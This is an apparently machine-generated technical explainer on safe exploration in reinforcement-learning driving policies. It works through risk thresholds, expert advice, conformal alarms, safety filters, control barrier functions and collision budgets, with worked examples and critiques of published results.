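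Suppose the predicted risk is 0.05 for keeping the lane, 0.10 for braking and 0.30 for merging. Under safe self-exploration, the car keeps its lane. Without any merges, it collects no new data that could lower the 0.30 estimate, so it keeps its lane the next time too, and the policy never learns to merge.

A ceiling on predicted risk avoids this. If the car may take any action with a predicted risk below 0.35, all three are allowed, and the policy can choose the one with the highest expected reward or information gain. Suppose the predictor's estimate of 0.30 carries as much weight as 10 past merges with 3 anomalies. If the car then completes 20 merges with one anomaly, the updated estimate is $4/30$, or about 0.13.

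If the estimate of 0.30 is accurate, the first 100 of those merges would include about 30 anomalies. Most might be harmless, but if one in ten ended in a collision, there would be three collisions. A ceiling of 0.35 is therefore reasonable in a simulator and perhaps on a closed course with dummy cars. On a public road it would be reckless unless the anomalies it allows are known to be mild.

With learning from intervention, the result depends on the threshold above which the overseer takes control. If it is 0.35, the learner merges by itself. If it is 0.20, the overseer takes control, and the learner sees a good merge only if the overseer merges instead of braking.

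A less obvious weakness of joint execution is that it can favor an overly cautious learner over a competent overseer. Suppose the overseer proposes a well-timed merge with a predicted risk of 0.22, while the learner proposes staying in the lane, with a predicted risk of 0.05. The learner gets control because its action has the lower predicted risk, so the car fails to merge. To prevent this, engineers could sometimes give the overseer control even when its action has the higher predicted risk, provided that risk is below the ceiling.

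Picking the lowest of many noisy risk estimates also tends to select underestimates, just as offline reinforcement learning tends to select overestimated values. If seven actions all have a true risk of 0.10 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the lowest estimate will average about 0.06.

### Asking for advice when uncertain

In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), the learner calls on an expert policy in response to a warning derived from its own predictions of return. The system uses no labelled errors or dynamics model.

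For each action, the learner predicts a whole distribution of returns instead of a single average. It does this with several output branches, or *heads*, each trained on a different part of the learner's experience. From each head $h$, the system computes the *conditional value at risk*, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{(h)}$, which is the average return in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Disagreement among the heads indicates a lack of knowledge:

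$$U^{\text{epi}}(o_t)=\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{a}\operatorname{Var}_h\!\big(\text{CVaR}_\alpha^{(h)}(o_t,a)\big),$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors observe and $N_A$ is the number of actions. If three heads put the CVaR of crossing a junction at −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the variance for that action is 0.06. Averaging over all actions makes this a measure of how unfamiliar the situation is.

For inherent risk, such as a car that may be hidden behind a wall, the system considers only the action $a^*$ that the learner intends to take. It averages the heads' predictions $\mu_{\tilde\tau}$ at each of several points $\tilde\tau$ in the lower tail of the distribution, and measures their spread:

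$$U^{\text{ale}}(o_t,a^*)=\operatorname{Var}_{\tilde\tau}\big[\mu_{\tilde\tau}(o_t,a^*)\big].$$

Tail returns of −1, −0.6 and −0.2 have a variance of about 0.11, while 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 have a variance of less than 0.01. But variance measures how spread out the returns are, not how bad they are. If a collision is certain and every tail return is −1, the variance is zero, and the system could miss the most dangerous case unless the disagreement among heads is high.

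The learner asks for advice if either measure exceeds the $\beta$-th percentile of its own recent values. The expert then drives for a fixed number of steps, the *commitment*, which gives the learner a coherent piece of driving to learn from. The learner cannot ask again during the *cooldown* that follows. A budget also limits the share of training in which advice is available.

An optional rule ends a commitment early. It returns control to the learner if the estimated probability that the learner's action has a better CVaR than the expert's exceeds $\lambda\rho^{t_c}$, where $t_c$ is the number of steps since the commitment began. For example, if the CVaR estimates are 0.5 for the learner's action and 0.4 for the expert's, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability that the learner's action is better is 76%. With $\lambda=\rho=0.9$, the threshold falls from 90% to 81% and then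 73%, so the learner regains control after two steps. But both estimates come from the learner, so an overconfident learner will reject good advice.

#### The CARLA experiment

Abouelazm and colleagues tested this at simulated intersections without traffic lights. The policy receives a camera image, a lidar map and the car's own motion. It controls only acceleration, while a separate controller follows the route. The expert is CARLA's rule-based driver, which is given the exact position of every vehicle. They trained the policy at several T-junctions and four-way intersections and tested it at three others. For each setting, they ran training three times and evaluated each trained policy three times. Density is the number of vehicles as a share of the maximum.

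| Training setup | Success at density 0.75 | Success at density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 step of advice, 1 of cooldown, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 and 5, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 and 5, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 5 and 5, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| 5 and 5, 75% budget, early stop | 72.1% | 59.3% |

The best setting raised success by 5 to 7 percentage points. The evidence for this gain is modest, because there were three training runs and the standard deviations were mostly about as large as the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues nevertheless put the probability that their best version beats the baseline above 75%. Single steps of advice had little or no benefit. With a 75% budget, the policy did worse than with no advice, which the researchers attribute to excessive reliance on the expert. The early stop recovered most of this loss but slightly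 reduced success at a 50% budget.

Even the best of these policies collided, left the road or ran out of time in 26% of the runs at the lower density and 39% at the higher one. These figures measure the policies after training, so they show that advice can produce a better driver, but not how many collisions it prevented during training.

#### Why a percentile does not limit risk

A percentile threshold flags a roughly constant share of steps. If $\beta$ is 90, each measure exceeds its threshold on about 10% of steps while conditions are stable. If the two measures were independent, at least one would exceed its threshold on 19% of steps. If the expert drove for a five-step commitment after each request and the learner then drove for a five-step cooldown, the learner would drive about four more steps on average before the next request. The expert would therefore drive about 35% of the time.

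That share would be much the same on an empty road and in a crowded market street. When the car first enters the street, most steps exceed the old threshold, but once the recent values are all high, only the highest tenth trigger a request. The rule uses an expert's time sensibly, since it directs advice to the steps where the learner is most uncertain, but it does not bound the probability of a collision. The cooldown shows this most clearly, because the learner cannot get help for a fixed number of steps, whatever happens.

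Abouelazm and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold. During testing, the car braked to a stop whenever the inherent-risk measure exceeded the 90th percentile of values from a separate validation set. This raised success to 76.1% at the lower density and 67.2% at the higher one. A fixed threshold does trigger more often on a more dangerous road, but it still has no known relation to the number of collisions, and it can become outdated as the policy learns.

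### Combining several warnings into one score

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a system called RAIL, which computes danger more directly and corrects the action by degrees. It uses three *cues*, each between 0 and 1. One compares the curve that the car planned with the curve it actually drove, to detect faulty or manipulated steering. Another is high when lidar readings look unlike normal ones. The third depends on the time to collision:

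$$r_{\text{TTC}}=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d}{\tau v}\Big),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the most threatening object, $v$ is the closing speed and $\tau$ sets the time scale. A *noisy-OR* combines the cues $r_i$ into one score, using weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\text{IRS}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-w_i r_i).$$

The formula treats each $w_i r_i$ as an independent probability of danger and computes the chance that at least one danger is real. The weights are 0.3 for steering, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for lidar, and RAIL acts when the score exceeds 0.3. If the cues are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is

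$$1-(1-0.06)(1-0.32)(1-0.03)\approx 0.38,$$

so RAIL corrects the action.

The paper presents the noisy-OR as a way to let one strong cue trigger a correction, but these weights largely prevent that. If either the steering cue or the lidar cue is at its maximum of 1 and the other cues are 0, the score is exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. The time-to-collision cue can trigger a correction alone only if it is above 0.75, which with a time scale of 2 seconds means that a collision is less than 0.6 seconds away. In practice the cues often rise together, because a phantom obstacle in the lidar data also shortens the apparent time to collision.

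When the score is too high, RAIL chooses one of several simple corrections, such as limiting the speed or adding some braking, and blends the corrected action $\tilde a$ with the policy's action $a$:

$$u=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\tilde a.$$

The authority $\alpha$ grows with the score. If the policy would accelerate at 1 m/s², the correction is to brake at 3 m/s² and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the car brakes at 1 m/s². Blending avoids sudden jumps, but the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the policy would steer left around an obstacle and the correction would steer right, averaging them can steer the car straight into it.

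RAIL counts a correction as successful if no human takeover follows within a set time, and it uses these results to learn which correction to use. If a person doesn't take over because they failed to notice a danger, RAIL therefore still counts the correction as a success.

The tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic automatically. The table compares RAIL with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that receives penalties for unsafe events, and with three methods that involve a person. HG-DAgger copies human corrections, and HACO and HAIM-DRL combine human guidance with reinforcement learning. The rate per 1,000 steps is calculated from the published totals.

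| Method | Training steps | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with penalties | 1,000,000 | 2,780 | 2.8 | 83% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 36 | 0.7 | 4% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 85% |
| RAIL | 30,000 | 29 | 1.0 | 85% |

RAIL had about 96 times fewer training violations than SAC, mostly because it trained for 33 times fewer steps. Its violation rate per step was about a third of SAC's. There is no real evidence that RAIL is safer than HACO or HAIM-DRL, since the totals differ by one violation and vary by about 10 between training runs. In testing, RAIL averaged 0.75 collisions or lane departures per drive, compared with 0.03 for a human driver. In CARLA, it had the highest success rate, at 41%, but its 12.4 test violations were slightly more than HAIM-DRL's 11.3 and HACO's 12.1.

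RAIL's advantage was larger under simulated attacks. When an attacker repeatedly distorted the steering or acceleration commands, 34% of RAIL's attacked drives ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 65% of HAIM-DRL's. When the attacker inserted a phantom object 4 m ahead in the lidar data, the rates were 11% and 20%. Removing the time-to-collision cue reduced RAIL's success rate in ordinary driving from 85% to 67%, a much larger drop than removing either of the other two cues caused.

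### Penalising unusual sequences

A predicted anomaly can also reduce the reward instead of changing the action. Kweider, Abou Kassem and Sandouk (2024), in *Anomalous State Sequence Modeling to Enhance Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, let a learner explore a harmless simulation, kept the sequences of states that involved no damage or violation, and trained an autoencoder on them. In a second environment, the learner's reward is

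$$r_t=\begin{cases} r_t^{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \eta_t\le\theta,\\ r_t^{\text{orig}}-\beta\,\eta_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta_t$ is the reconstruction error of the recent sequence and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The threshold $\theta$ is the 95th percentile of errors on safe sequences, so about 5% of safe sequences would incur a penalty too. Scoring a sequence can reveal a slow drift towards the edge of the lane that no single state would.

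In MetaDrive, the average cost per drive fell from 19.7 to 15.3, while the reward fell only from 0.84 to 0.80. In a task where a simple robot must reach a goal and avoid hazards, the cost barely changed, from 53.1 to 52.9. A penalty also comes after the learner has entered the unusual state, so it can make the policy avoid similar states later but can't prevent the first entry.

### How predictors fail

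**Confident errors far from the data.** Members of an ensemble that learned from the same data can all be wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery area in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement among the models stayed low everywhere, including the slippery area, and a car that relied on it hit an obstacle. A car that checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with one another also hit an obstacle, because estimates based on the same wrong model can agree perfectly.

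The difference between the predicted state and the one the car observed a moment later did reveal the problem. Cao and Bansal's own system evaluates the worst state within a certain distance of the prediction, and increases that distance when recent predictions were poor. It intervened early enough to steer around the obstacle. Engineers can log the same difference for any predictor. If it rises while disagreement stays low, the ensemble's members are agreeing on wrong predictions. However, this warning comes only after the car has entered the unfamiliar area, so the car has to be able to survive the first wrong prediction.

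False alarms can stop the car from learning a manoeuvre. Suppose a merge takes 40 steps and the car abandons it at the first alarm. If false alarms are independent and occur at 1% of steps, the car completes 67% of safe merges. At 5%, it completes 13%, so the policy gets plenty of practice at approaching gaps but almost none at entering them. Average safety figures may not reveal this problem. Removing RAIL's penalty for using corrections reduced violations slightly, from 0.75 to 0.72 per drive, but it also reduced average speed from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and success from 85% to 74%. It is better to count completed attempts at each manoeuvre. If that count stays near zero while training continues, the predictor is probably blocking the manoeuvre.

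**Novelty treated as danger.** Like a screening detector, a predictor based on disagreement or reconstruction error will flag a competent merge into a tight gap because it is new. Engineers can check for this fault by testing a sample of the flagged actions in simulation and on a closed course. If these are no more harmful than unflagged actions, the score measures unfamiliarity. Engineers can also add many copies of a known dangerous manoeuvre to the training data and retrain the predictor. If the predicted risk falls, the predictor is rating the manoeuvre as safer because it is common.

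The predictor, like screening and review, can miss dangerous errors that look normal because they are common in the logs, such as tailgating. The dynamics model even predicts tailgating well, because the car in front usually doesn't brake hard. Engineers can look for this problem by checking the predicted risk three seconds before each accident or near-miss. If it was low in 8 cases out of 10, the predictor is missing most of the danger, even if its average accuracy is high.

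The predictor becomes less accurate as the policy changes, because it learned how traffic responds to the old policy. When the policy becomes more assertive, for example, other drivers brake later or refuse to yield. Training can make this worse, since maximising reward under a limit on predicted risk will push the policy towards actions whose risk the predictor underestimates. Engineers should therefore compare predictions with outcomes separately for each version of the policy. If 45 of 100 merges with a predicted risk of 0.30 lead to anomalies, the excess of 15 over the expected 30 is more than three standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance.

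### Setting the alarm threshold with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold with a stated error rate, which none of the thresholds so far has. It ranks a new score among past scores, without assuming any particular distribution. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a system that warns drivers. The system simulates the traffic a short time ahead and warns them if, for example, the predicted distance to another car is too small. Conformal prediction limits the share of dangerous situations that occur without a warning.

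Suppose engineers have $n$ examples of dangerous situations, with predicted risks sorted from lowest to highest. To miss at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new dangers, they raise an alarm whenever the risk is at least as high as the $k$-th lowest of these, where

$$k=\lfloor \epsilon(n+1)\rfloor .$$

If the new situation's score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores, the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most $k/(n+1)$. With 30 examples and $\epsilon=5\%$, $k$ is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores and the chance of a miss is at most $1/31$, or 3.2%. A 5% limit requires at least 19 examples, and a 1% limit requires at least 99.

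The guarantee holds for any predictor, even one that gives random risk scores, but it covers only missed dangers. The number of false alarms depends on how good the predictor is. With random scores, the threshold would be so low that the alarm sounded nearly all the time. In many of Luo and colleagues' tests, false alarms were below 1%.

The 3.2% is also an average over all the sets of 30 examples that the engineers might have collected. For the one set they have, there is a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) that the true miss rate is above 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, they need 59 examples. Luo and colleagues add that misses can be correlated. This hardly matters to an individual driver, who rarely meets more than one dangerous situation, but a company with a large fleet could see many failures at once. Luo and colleagues found little correlation in two real driving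 datasets. There is more reason to expect correlation in a fleet of exploring cars that all run the same new policy.

Recent monitors for learning robots often limit false alarms instead. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) considers a threshold based on the highest score in each of a set of successful runs. With 99 successful runs and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th lowest of these scores, and at most 5% of new successful runs should raise an alarm. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee with a threshold that changes over the course of a run. This approach needs no recorded failures, which makes it attractive for driving. However, the guarantee limits needless interruptions to the learner but does not limit missed dangers, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

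### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that old and new situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A new situation is then equally likely to have any rank among the old ones when they are sorted by danger. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* that every policy update violates this assumption. Recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car do not show what they would do if the car accelerated. Robot monitors usually avoid the problem by keeping the policy fixed, which an exploring car can't do for long. *SAFECAST* (2026), for example, uses a fixed policy while it trains, calibrates and tests the monitor.

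One remedy is to recalibrate after each update and add a margin for the next one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues predict a pedestrian's path and calibrate a radius $q_j$ around it that holds for the current policy $\pi_j$. They then assume that a small change in the car's actions can cause only a small change in the pedestrian's path, at most $\beta_T$ times as large. The radius for the next policy is therefore about

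$$r_{j+1}=q_j+\beta_T\,\lVert\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\rVert .$$

If $q_j$ is 1.2 m, $\beta_T$ is 0.5 m per m/s² and no acceleration changes by more than 1 m/s², the new radius is 1.7 m. Larger policy changes need larger margins, so the car must keep further away or learn in smaller steps.

The assumption is doubtful for people. If a car approaches slightly faster, a pedestrian may wait instead of crossing, and after a few seconds they are metres from where they would otherwise have been. The method also needs at least 150 runs under each version of the policy to be 95% confident of a 10% limit on errors, and about 600 for a 5% limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested it in simulation, with a car and a pedestrian and with a quadcopter. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin and also has to assume a limit on how much a policy change can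 alter the score. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses the case where several learning agents change one another's surroundings.

Another remedy keeps adjusting the threshold while the car drives. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Cao and Bansal use to decide how far to distrust their world model, updates the permitted error rate $\alpha_t$ after every step:

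$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last prediction error was larger than allowed for, and 0 if not. After each such miss the system becomes more cautious. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses the same method because a learning policy keeps changing which states and actions occur.

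The guarantee no longer needs exchangeability, but it applies only to the average over time. The share of misses in $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda)/(T\lambda)$. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and one point after 9,600. Even then, the misses can be concentrated in the most dangerous moments. A car could make 950 accurate predictions while following its lane, then miss 50 in a row during a merge, and still meet the 5% target exactly.

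Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, restrict the policy instead of adjusting the alarm. They start from a reference policy $\pi_0$ that is known to be safe, and limit how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ may make any action:

$$\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\le\beta .$$

If the reference policy takes a tight gap in 1% of cases and $\beta$ is 5, the new policy may take it in at most 5%. The expected harm is then at most five times that of the reference policy in the same situations. Data from the reference policy often justifies a larger $\beta$ than this worst-case bound would, and the method uses that data to find the largest value that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. Prinster and colleagues warn against estimating the risk of many candidate policies and picking the boldest that looks safe, because this favours candidates whose estimated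 risk is too low by chance.

They tested the method on medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, not on driving, where one action changes the situations that follow. The ratios also multiply across decisions, so if each of 40 decisions in a merge is 1.1 times as likely as under the reference policy, the whole sequence is about 45 times as likely. If the reference policy never enters a tight gap, no value of $\beta$ allows the new policy to try it.

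## Blocking unsafe actions and setting a risk budget

Other ways to limit risk do not depend on how unusual an action looks. An *action filter* (also called a shield, safety cage or safety layer) checks each proposed action against a rule about distances, speeds or possible collisions, and blocks or replaces the action if it breaks the rule. A risk budget applies to the whole policy and limits the expected number of unsafe events per episode.

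### Braking rules for following another car

Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, trained a simulated car to stay 2 seconds behind another car in a single motorway lane. The policy controls only the accelerator and the brake, and two *safety cages* set a minimum level of braking. One uses the time headway, $\text{TH}=x/v$, where $x$ is the distance to the car ahead and $v$ is the following car's speed. The other uses the time to collision, $\text{TTC}=x/v_{\text{rel}}$, where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. On a scale from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking), the minimum levels are

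$$b_{\text{TH}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{TH}>1.6\\ 1-0.5\,\text{TH} & 1.0<\text{TH}\le 1.6\\ 1.5-\text{TH} & 0.5<\text{TH}\le 1.0\\ 1 & \text{TH}\le 0.5\end{cases}\qquad b_{\text{TTC}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{TTC}>2.5\\ 1.25-0.5\,\text{TTC} & 1.5<\text{TTC}\le 2.5\\ 2-\text{TTC} & 1.0<\text{TTC}\le 1.5\\ 1 & \text{TTC}\le 1.0\end{cases}$$

The car applies the highest of these two levels and the policy's own choice. Suppose it is travelling at 25 m/s and closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead. The headway is 0.8 seconds, which requires a braking level of 0.7, and the time to collision is 2 seconds, which requires only 0.25. The car therefore brakes at 0.7 even if the policy wants to accelerate. The headway rule is needed because two cars driving bumper to bumper at the same speed have an infinite time to collision.

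The policy without cages had 30 collisions in 5,000 training episodes of up to five minutes each, and the policy with cages had none. Learning was fastest when the policy lost 0.1 points of reward on each step that breached a cage.

These rules do not account for road friction, although the simulated friction coefficient varied from 0.4 to 1.0. At 40 m/s and the lowest friction, a car needs at least 204 m to stop, but the cages would not react to a stationary obstacle until it was 100 m away. Training never included a stationary obstacle, because the car ahead always drove at 17 m/s or more. The result is therefore good evidence about following moving traffic, but provides little evidence about encountering a stationary queue around a bend.

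### What a stopping-distance check assumes

A filter can instead compare the gap directly with the distance the car needs to stop. With a delay $\tau$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $b$, an action passes if

$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}<\text{gap}.$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels about 4 m before it starts to brake and 16 m while braking, or 20 m in total. A gap of 25 m to a stationary obstacle passes the check. But if a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², stopping takes about 28 m, and the car hits the obstacle at roughly 18 km/h. Even on a dry road, a delay of 0.7 seconds instead of 0.3 would use up the whole gap.

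The calculation is correct in each case, but its inputs are wrong. Engineers could assume braking of 4 m/s² in all weather, but the car would then have to keep an extra 8 m of distance on dry roads. No braking assumption helps if the sensors miss the obstacle, because the filter then has no gap to check. A filter therefore needs a plan for conditions outside its assumptions. Mirzarazi's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning* (2024), proposes a safety layer that blocks unsafe actions and has a fail-safe strategy for when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for.

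### Checking everything the other cars could do

Most obstacles on a road move, so a safety filter can use *reachability analysis* to compute every position that another vehicle could reach in the next few seconds. It rejects a plan if the car's own path overlaps with any of them. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff built such a filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*. Their policy chooses between changing to the left lane, changing to the right lane and staying in its lane. For each choice, the filter generates possible paths of up to 2.7 seconds and adds an emergency stop at the end. The car would not normally carry out this stop, which is included to check whether the car could still stop safely after the manoeuvre.

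The predicted positions include all those that physics and traffic rules allow, but not, for example, those a vehicle could reach only by driving backwards on a motorway. If the filter finds no safe path for a choice, it sets the probability of that choice to zero. If it finds no safe path for any choice, a separate cruise controller takes over. The controller's developers have proved it safe under their assumptions.

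Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested their policies on 5.1 hours of recorded German motorway traffic. They removed one car from each recording and tasked the policy with driving from that car's first position to its last. With the filter on, the policies caused no collisions in training or testing. However, the other cars only repeated their recorded movements, and the evaluation left out collisions that the policy's car did not cause, such as another car hitting it from behind.

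The team also used a formula for the safe distance between two cars, in the reward and to measure how often the policy drove too close:

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_f^2-v_l^2}{2a_{\max}}+v_f\,t_{\text{react}},$$

where $v_f$ and $v_l$ are the speeds of the following and leading cars. The reaction time is 0.32 seconds, and the maximum deceleration of 11.5 m/s² comes from typical values for midsize cars. Because the formula assumes that both cars brake equally hard, it requires only 9.6 m between two cars driving at 30 m/s. If the leading car brakes at 11.5 m/s² but the following car manages only 6 m/s², the necessary distance is about 45 m.

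Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that these physical limits are crucial. Assumed limits that are too wide make the predicted positions fill the road, leaving the car nowhere to go, while a real driver can exceed limits that are too narrow and do something the prediction ruled out.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* limits how quickly a car may use up its safety margin. It is a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the car has margin to spare and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter allows an action only if

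$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa h,$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. With a large margin, $h$ may fall quickly. As the margin shrinks, $h$ has to fall more slowly, and at zero it must not fall at all. If the policy's action breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

For a stationary obstacle, $h$ can be the gap minus the stopping distance. In the earlier example, with a gap of 25 m, braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, $h$ is 4.8 m. Working out the condition for the car's acceleration $u$ gives

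$$u\le\frac{\kappa h-v}{\tau+v/b}.$$

With $\kappa=1$ per second, this is about −3.5 m/s², so the car already has to brake fairly firmly, although it could still stop in time. With a gap of 60 m, the limit is about +9.9 m/s², which doesn't restrict the car in practice. At $h=0$, the car must brake at 5.3 m/s², just within the assumed 6 m/s². On the wet road, where only 4 m/s² is possible, the filter would require more braking than the tyres can provide.

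Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. Other road users' movements also change the gap, so the condition has to hold for anything they might do. The filter therefore needs the same kind of assumptions as reachability analysis. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such filters can make the whole system safe but don't directly solve the problem of finding the best policy within the safety limits.

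### Timid and dependent learners

Two objections to filters are that they make a policy too cautious and that the policy comes to depend on them. Krasowski and colleagues tested their policies with and without the filter. The ranges in the table cover two types of neural network.

| Filter in training | Filter in testing | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.8% to 1.3% | 95% to 97% |
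| Off | On | 0% | 87% |
| On | On | 0% | 75% to 88% |
| On | Off | 23% to 27% | 25% to 62% less often than with the filter off throughout |

With the filter on, the policies reached their goals less often. Krasowski and colleagues argue that the policies did not hold up traffic, because the cars' average speeds were almost identical to those of the recorded drivers. But the traffic was probably light, and the recorded drivers changed lanes in only about one scenario in ten. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that in dense traffic the predicted positions leave the car little room.

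The merge into dense traffic is a much harder case. The safe-distance formula requires 1.6 m in front and 1.6 m behind for a car travelling at 5 m/s among cars of the same speed, so a 4 m car needs a gap of 7.2 m. In Bouton and colleagues' simulation, the gaps can be under 2 m. A filter with this rule could let the car drive alongside and see whether somebody yields, but it would block the merge until the gap had more than tripled.

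The last row of the table is evidence that policies trained with the filter came to depend on it. They never experienced dangerous situations or the penalties for them, so they hadn't learned to avoid them. One solution is to keep the filter on permanently, since none of the policies collided while it was on. But this makes the filter a single point of failure, and a policy that has never handled danger offers little protection if the filter's assumptions are wrong. Another solution is to train without the filter in a simulator and switch it on for real driving. This worked as well in the tests as training with the filter, but it isn't possible for a car exploring on a real road.

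Kuutti and colleagues found no such dependence. They switched off the cages after training and tested each policy for up to 10 hours of simulated driving. The policy trained with cages kept a headway of at least 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 seconds for the one trained without them, and neither collided. With a much smaller neural network, the policy trained without cages collided in all 120 test drives, while the one trained with them had no collisions. The policies trained with cages also kept a safer distance when the car ahead tried to cause a crash.

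The two studies probably disagree partly because their policies learn different things from an intervention. Kuutti and colleagues' policy can propose a dangerous action and loses reward when it breaches a cage. The Munich system's policy cannot select a blocked action, so it never learns that the action was bad. The tasks also differ, since following a car in one lane is much easier than changing lanes, and Kuutti and colleagues' reward already teaches the policy to keep its distance.

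Engineers can measure how much a policy depends on its filter by regularly testing the policy in simulation with the filter off. They can also track how often the filter blocks an action the policy proposes. If that rate stays high while the car drives without a collision, the safety comes from the filter rather than the policy.

### Putting a price on collisions

With a risk budget, the learner has to maximise the expected return $J_R(\pi)$ while keeping the expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ at or below the limit $d$. Most learning methods can only maximise a single number, so a common approach is to give unsafe events a price $\lambda$ and maximise the *Lagrangian*

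$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

After each round of training, the method compares the observed cost $\hat J_C$ with the budget and adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big\}.$$

The penalty per collision rises when the expected number of collisions is over the budget and falls when it is under. The step size $\eta$ determines how fast the penalty changes. Suppose an aggressive way of merging adds 0.1 to the expected return and 0.04 to the expected number of collisions. With a penalty of 2, merging this way changes the return net of penalties by $0.1-0.08=0.02$, so the policy will use it. If the penalty rises to 3, the net change becomes $0.1-0.12=-0.02$ and the policy will stop using it.

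The collision penalty reacts only to collisions that have already happened. Suppose the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode, the policy starts out averaging 0.5, and the penalty starts at 0 with a step size of 0.5. Each update then raises the penalty by 0.2. If the policy's driving doesn't change until the penalty reaches 2, the car will drive through ten updates first. At 100 episodes per update, it will have had 500 collisions, five times what the budget allows. A higher starting penalty would prevent many of these collisions, but the policy might then never attempt a merge.

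The usual guarantee applies only once training has settled down, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Safety critics

A *safety critic* can react before a collision. It is a learned function that estimates the future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}c_k\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big].$$

The critic can steer the policy away from unsafe actions during training, and a filter can use it to block them. But the critic learns from unsafe events, which are rare when training goes well, so its estimates are least reliable for the unsafe actions it is meant to identify.

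Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with this by making the critic pessimistic. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. It also learns a model of how the vehicle moves, and adds a penalty to the estimated cost wherever the model is uncertain. At each step, the learner may carry out its own action only if

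$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_C(s_t,a_t)<d,$$

where $Q_C$ is now the pessimistic estimate, discounted and computed on the assumption that the cautious policy drives from the next step on. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over immediately. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the estimate for a merge at the start of an episode is 0.06, plus 0.08 for uncertainty. The total of 0.14 is too high, so the cautious policy drives. Once more data has reduced the uncertainty penalty to 0.02, the total is 0.08 and the learner may try the merge.

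SOOPER also reduces the risk that the learner will depend on the cautious policy. The learner practises in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected. This rewards the learner for avoiding the takeover whenever it can safely do better.

The discount factor $\gamma$ could let dangerous actions pass the check. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten decisions per second, $\gamma^t$ falls below 0.1 after 23 seconds. If no cost has accumulated by then, even an action with an estimated cost of 1, meaning a certain collision, would fit within a budget of 0.1. Engineers would need a discount factor much closer to 1 or a check that doesn't discount costs.

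### What an average allows

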